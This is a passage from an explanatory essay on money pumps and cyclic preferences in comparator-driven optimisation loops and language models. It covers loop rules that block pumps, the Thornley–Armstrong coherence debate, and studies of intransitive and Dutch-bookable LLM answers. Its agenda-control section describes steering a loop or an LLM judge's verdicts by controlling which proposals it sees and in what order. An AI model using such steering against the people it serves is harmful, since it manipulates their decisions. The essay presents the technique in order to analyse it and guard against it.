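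These replies defend the claim that cyclic preferences are irrational. Someone who runs a loop has the more practical aim of stopping the loss of money. A programmer can write a refusal into the code whether or not a person who behaved that way would be rational. But the basic loop can't use resolute choice, just as it can't use foresight, because it has nowhere to store a plan.

Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, question how much the money-pump argument proves, even if everyone should avoid pumps. They show that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. To derive a consistent ordering of the options, they have to add a requirement they call maximal opportunism and two other conditions.

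### Ending the pump but keeping the cycle

A small change to the loop can stop the money pump without changing the comparator. The table shows the results when the margins are $3, $2 and $1, the loop starts at A, and the trader charges as much as possible. The last column is the fees plus the comparator's margin for A over the final candidate.

| Rule | Changes accepted | Fees | Loss by the comparator's own margins |
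|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | A to B to C to A, repeatedly | $6 per lap | $6 per lap |
| Never take back a replaced candidate | A to B to C | $5 | $6 |
| Subtract $1.50 for each switch | A to B to C | $2 | $3 |
| Also beat the start, counting all fees so far | A to B | $3 | none |

Refusing old candidates prevents further laps but doesn't reduce the loss from the first. The loop keeps the dollar it would have paid to return to A, but it is left with C, which the comparator rates $1 below A, so the loss is still equivalent to a full lap. A trader can also get around a list of old candidates by changing a comma in A and offering it as new.

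The comparator subtracts the $1.50 in the third rule, but nobody collects it. The deduction works because it exceeds the narrowest win in the cycle. With a deduction of $0.50, the trader could still take $4.50 per lap.

The last rule is the most reliable and needs only one extra comparison for each challenger that beats the incumbent. The challenger, with all fees to date deducted, must also beat the starting candidate with no fees. If there is a cycle among candidates that are all better than the start, the trader can still go around it, but only until the fees have used up their advantage over the start. The drawback is that in the example the loop stays at B and turns down C, even though the comparator prefers C to B and the trader might have offered C for free.

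### Agenda control

A person who controls the proposals can also exploit a cycle without involving money, by steering the loop to a particular candidate. Political scientists call this agenda control. For example, someone who wants c in the four-candidate record can follow the earlier route from b by proposing a, then d, then c, even though all three of Miller's voters prefer b to c. This person then has to stop the loop or keep a and b from being proposed again, because both beat c.

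Agenda control doesn't require a price or a return to an earlier candidate. Here a, d and c are all new to the loop, so a rule against taking back old candidates doesn't prevent it. Requiring each challenger to also beat the starting candidate, b, does prevent it, because b beats c.

The same check limits how far the loop can move under McKelvey's theorem. In the example with three judges, the loop started at the centre of the yolk and ended about 65 units away. If every challenger also had to beat the start, the loop could never get more than 20 units away, the limit for a single majority win, no matter how many challengers it accepted. Whoever controls the agenda can still pick a favourite among the candidates that beat the start.

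This can happen without anyone intending it. In many prompt optimisers, a language model writes the challengers, and if it tends to write longer texts, it can push the loop towards length much as a person could deliberately.

### Does exploitation lead to a utility function?

Some writers on AI safety expect advanced AI systems to behave as if they maximised a utility function, because otherwise other agents could exploit them. Armstrong (2009) writes in *Money pumping* that you are vulnerable to money pumps only to the extent that you deviate from the axioms of expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk. Read literally, this means that following the axioms protects you, but not that everyone who breaks them will lose money.

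Thornley (2023) objects in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorems cited for the stronger claim prove nothing about exploitation. The best-known theorem shows that preferences fit an expected-utility function if they satisfy certain axioms, including transitivity. Money-pump arguments are separate arguments for those axioms and rely on their own assumptions, such as that the agent ignores its past choices.

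Some theorems connect exploitation and consistency directly, but they have strong conditions. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes one by Bruno de Finetti about beliefs. If someone will take either side of a bet at the probabilities they state, an opponent can guarantee a profit exactly when those probabilities break the laws of probability. The result about margins that add up to zero is similar. Both apply only to a system that always trades at its stated prices. A loop that also checks challengers against the start doesn't do this, so its comparator can stay cyclic without the loop losing money.

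One response to Thornley's argument is that real AI systems rarely know what offers are coming, so they can't use foresight and even simple pumps may work on them. That is a good reason to expect trouble for a system without memory, but a system that remembers what it started with and what it has paid can avoid completing a pump without knowing future offers. The drawback of this policy is that the system turns down some good trades, as with C in the example.

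Exploitation turns a cyclic loop into a maximiser only if someone exploits the loop, its owner responds, and removing the cycles is the easiest response. The third condition is doubtful, because storing the starting candidate or capping the total fees takes a few lines of code, while making a panel of judges or a language model consistent is hard. Exploitation gives the owner a reason to stop the losses, but not necessarily to give the loop a utility function.

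Developers could also train language models to be consistent. Andrews proposes a training penalty that is zero exactly when a utility function, or a consistent set of probabilities, can explain a model's answers. He stresses that this is not enough for good behaviour, because the utility function could be terrible. Consistency can also improve without being the goal. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment in which Chandak and colleagues trained a model to forecast real events and found that its forecasts also became harder to exploit.

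### Attempts to pump people and language models

Most pump experiments on people use preference reversals, in which someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the one they turned down. In one recorded interview, a participant preferred bet B to bet A but valued A at 550 points and B at 400. An experimenter could sell this person A for 550, swap A for B, and buy B back for 400, gaining 150 points each time around the cycle. The participant refused to make the answers consistent even after the experimenter explained the pump.

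Other people do change their answers. In some experiments, people with preference reversals showed fewer of them after pumps imposed real losses, as Chu and Chu (1990) report in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*. But people may learn from any market, not just from being pumped. In a separate experiment with repeated auctions, bids generally agreed with choices after five rounds.

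Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper found in 2025 that language models' intransitive preferences can be exploited with money pumps. Most other researchers measure inconsistency and, at most, calculate what a trader could have earned. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives an example of such a calculation. At one set of prices, a shopper buys bundle 1 for $11, although bundle 2 costs $8. At another, the shopper buys bundle 2 for $9, although bundle 1 costs $7. A trader could buy each bundle when it is cheap and sell it to the shopper when it is expensive, making $4 on the first and $1 on the second. The $5 total is a quarter of the $20 the shopper spends.

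Ford and colleagues come closest to measuring margins in dollars. They gave six language models a description of a person's preferences and asked how much that person would pay to swap one flight, apartment or hotel room for another. If B is worth $30 more than A, and C is worth $20 more than B, then C should be worth $50 more than A. They ran 96 such checks on each model and found discrepancies larger than noise could explain in 6 checks for Qwen 3.6 27B and 66 for Claude Opus 4.8. A lower count doesn't necessarily mean a model is more consistent, because noisier answers make discrepancies harder to detect.

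The models also showed something like the human reversals. Ford and colleagues asked for the most the person would pay for each item separately. In 1 to 6 of 48 cases per model, the answers clearly favoured the offer that had lost the direct comparison. The researchers did not trade with the models, so these results show opportunities for a money pump but not how much it would earn.

Moral choices produced more cycles. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse, for seven kinds of violation. Each model answered 12 sets of questions. The more probable choices fit a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets and did not in the other 24. Coin flips would produce a consistent ranking of seven options only about once in 400 sets, so the models were far from random. But reversing the order of the two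 options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. Someone who controlled the order could therefore change the verdicts without changing the options.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking. As with the AlpacaEval judges, averaging removed cycles in the individual verdicts. This helps a loop only if the loop also averages, because a trader can exploit cycles in the verdicts the loop acts on.

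Other results suggest that a trader would have fewer cycles to exploit. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models rarely produced cycles across separate economic choices. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, think earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are, but they found less incoherence when models had time to reason. Wasson and colleagues tested models without giving them time to reason.

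*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that predicts the next word must have intransitive preferences, so a trader can always exploit it. That may be true across all the choices a model could face, but a given set of choices may not contain a cycle for the trader to find. GPT-5.2's choices fit a single ranking, with no cycle, in 10 of Wasson and colleagues' 12 sets.

A model can also be exploited if its probabilities are inconsistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of related events based on stock returns, and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. They found substantial inconsistency, and irrelevant details in the question could make it ten times worse. A loop whose comparator picks the candidate with the higher predicted chance of success could have the same problem if those predictions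 shift with the wording of each comparison.
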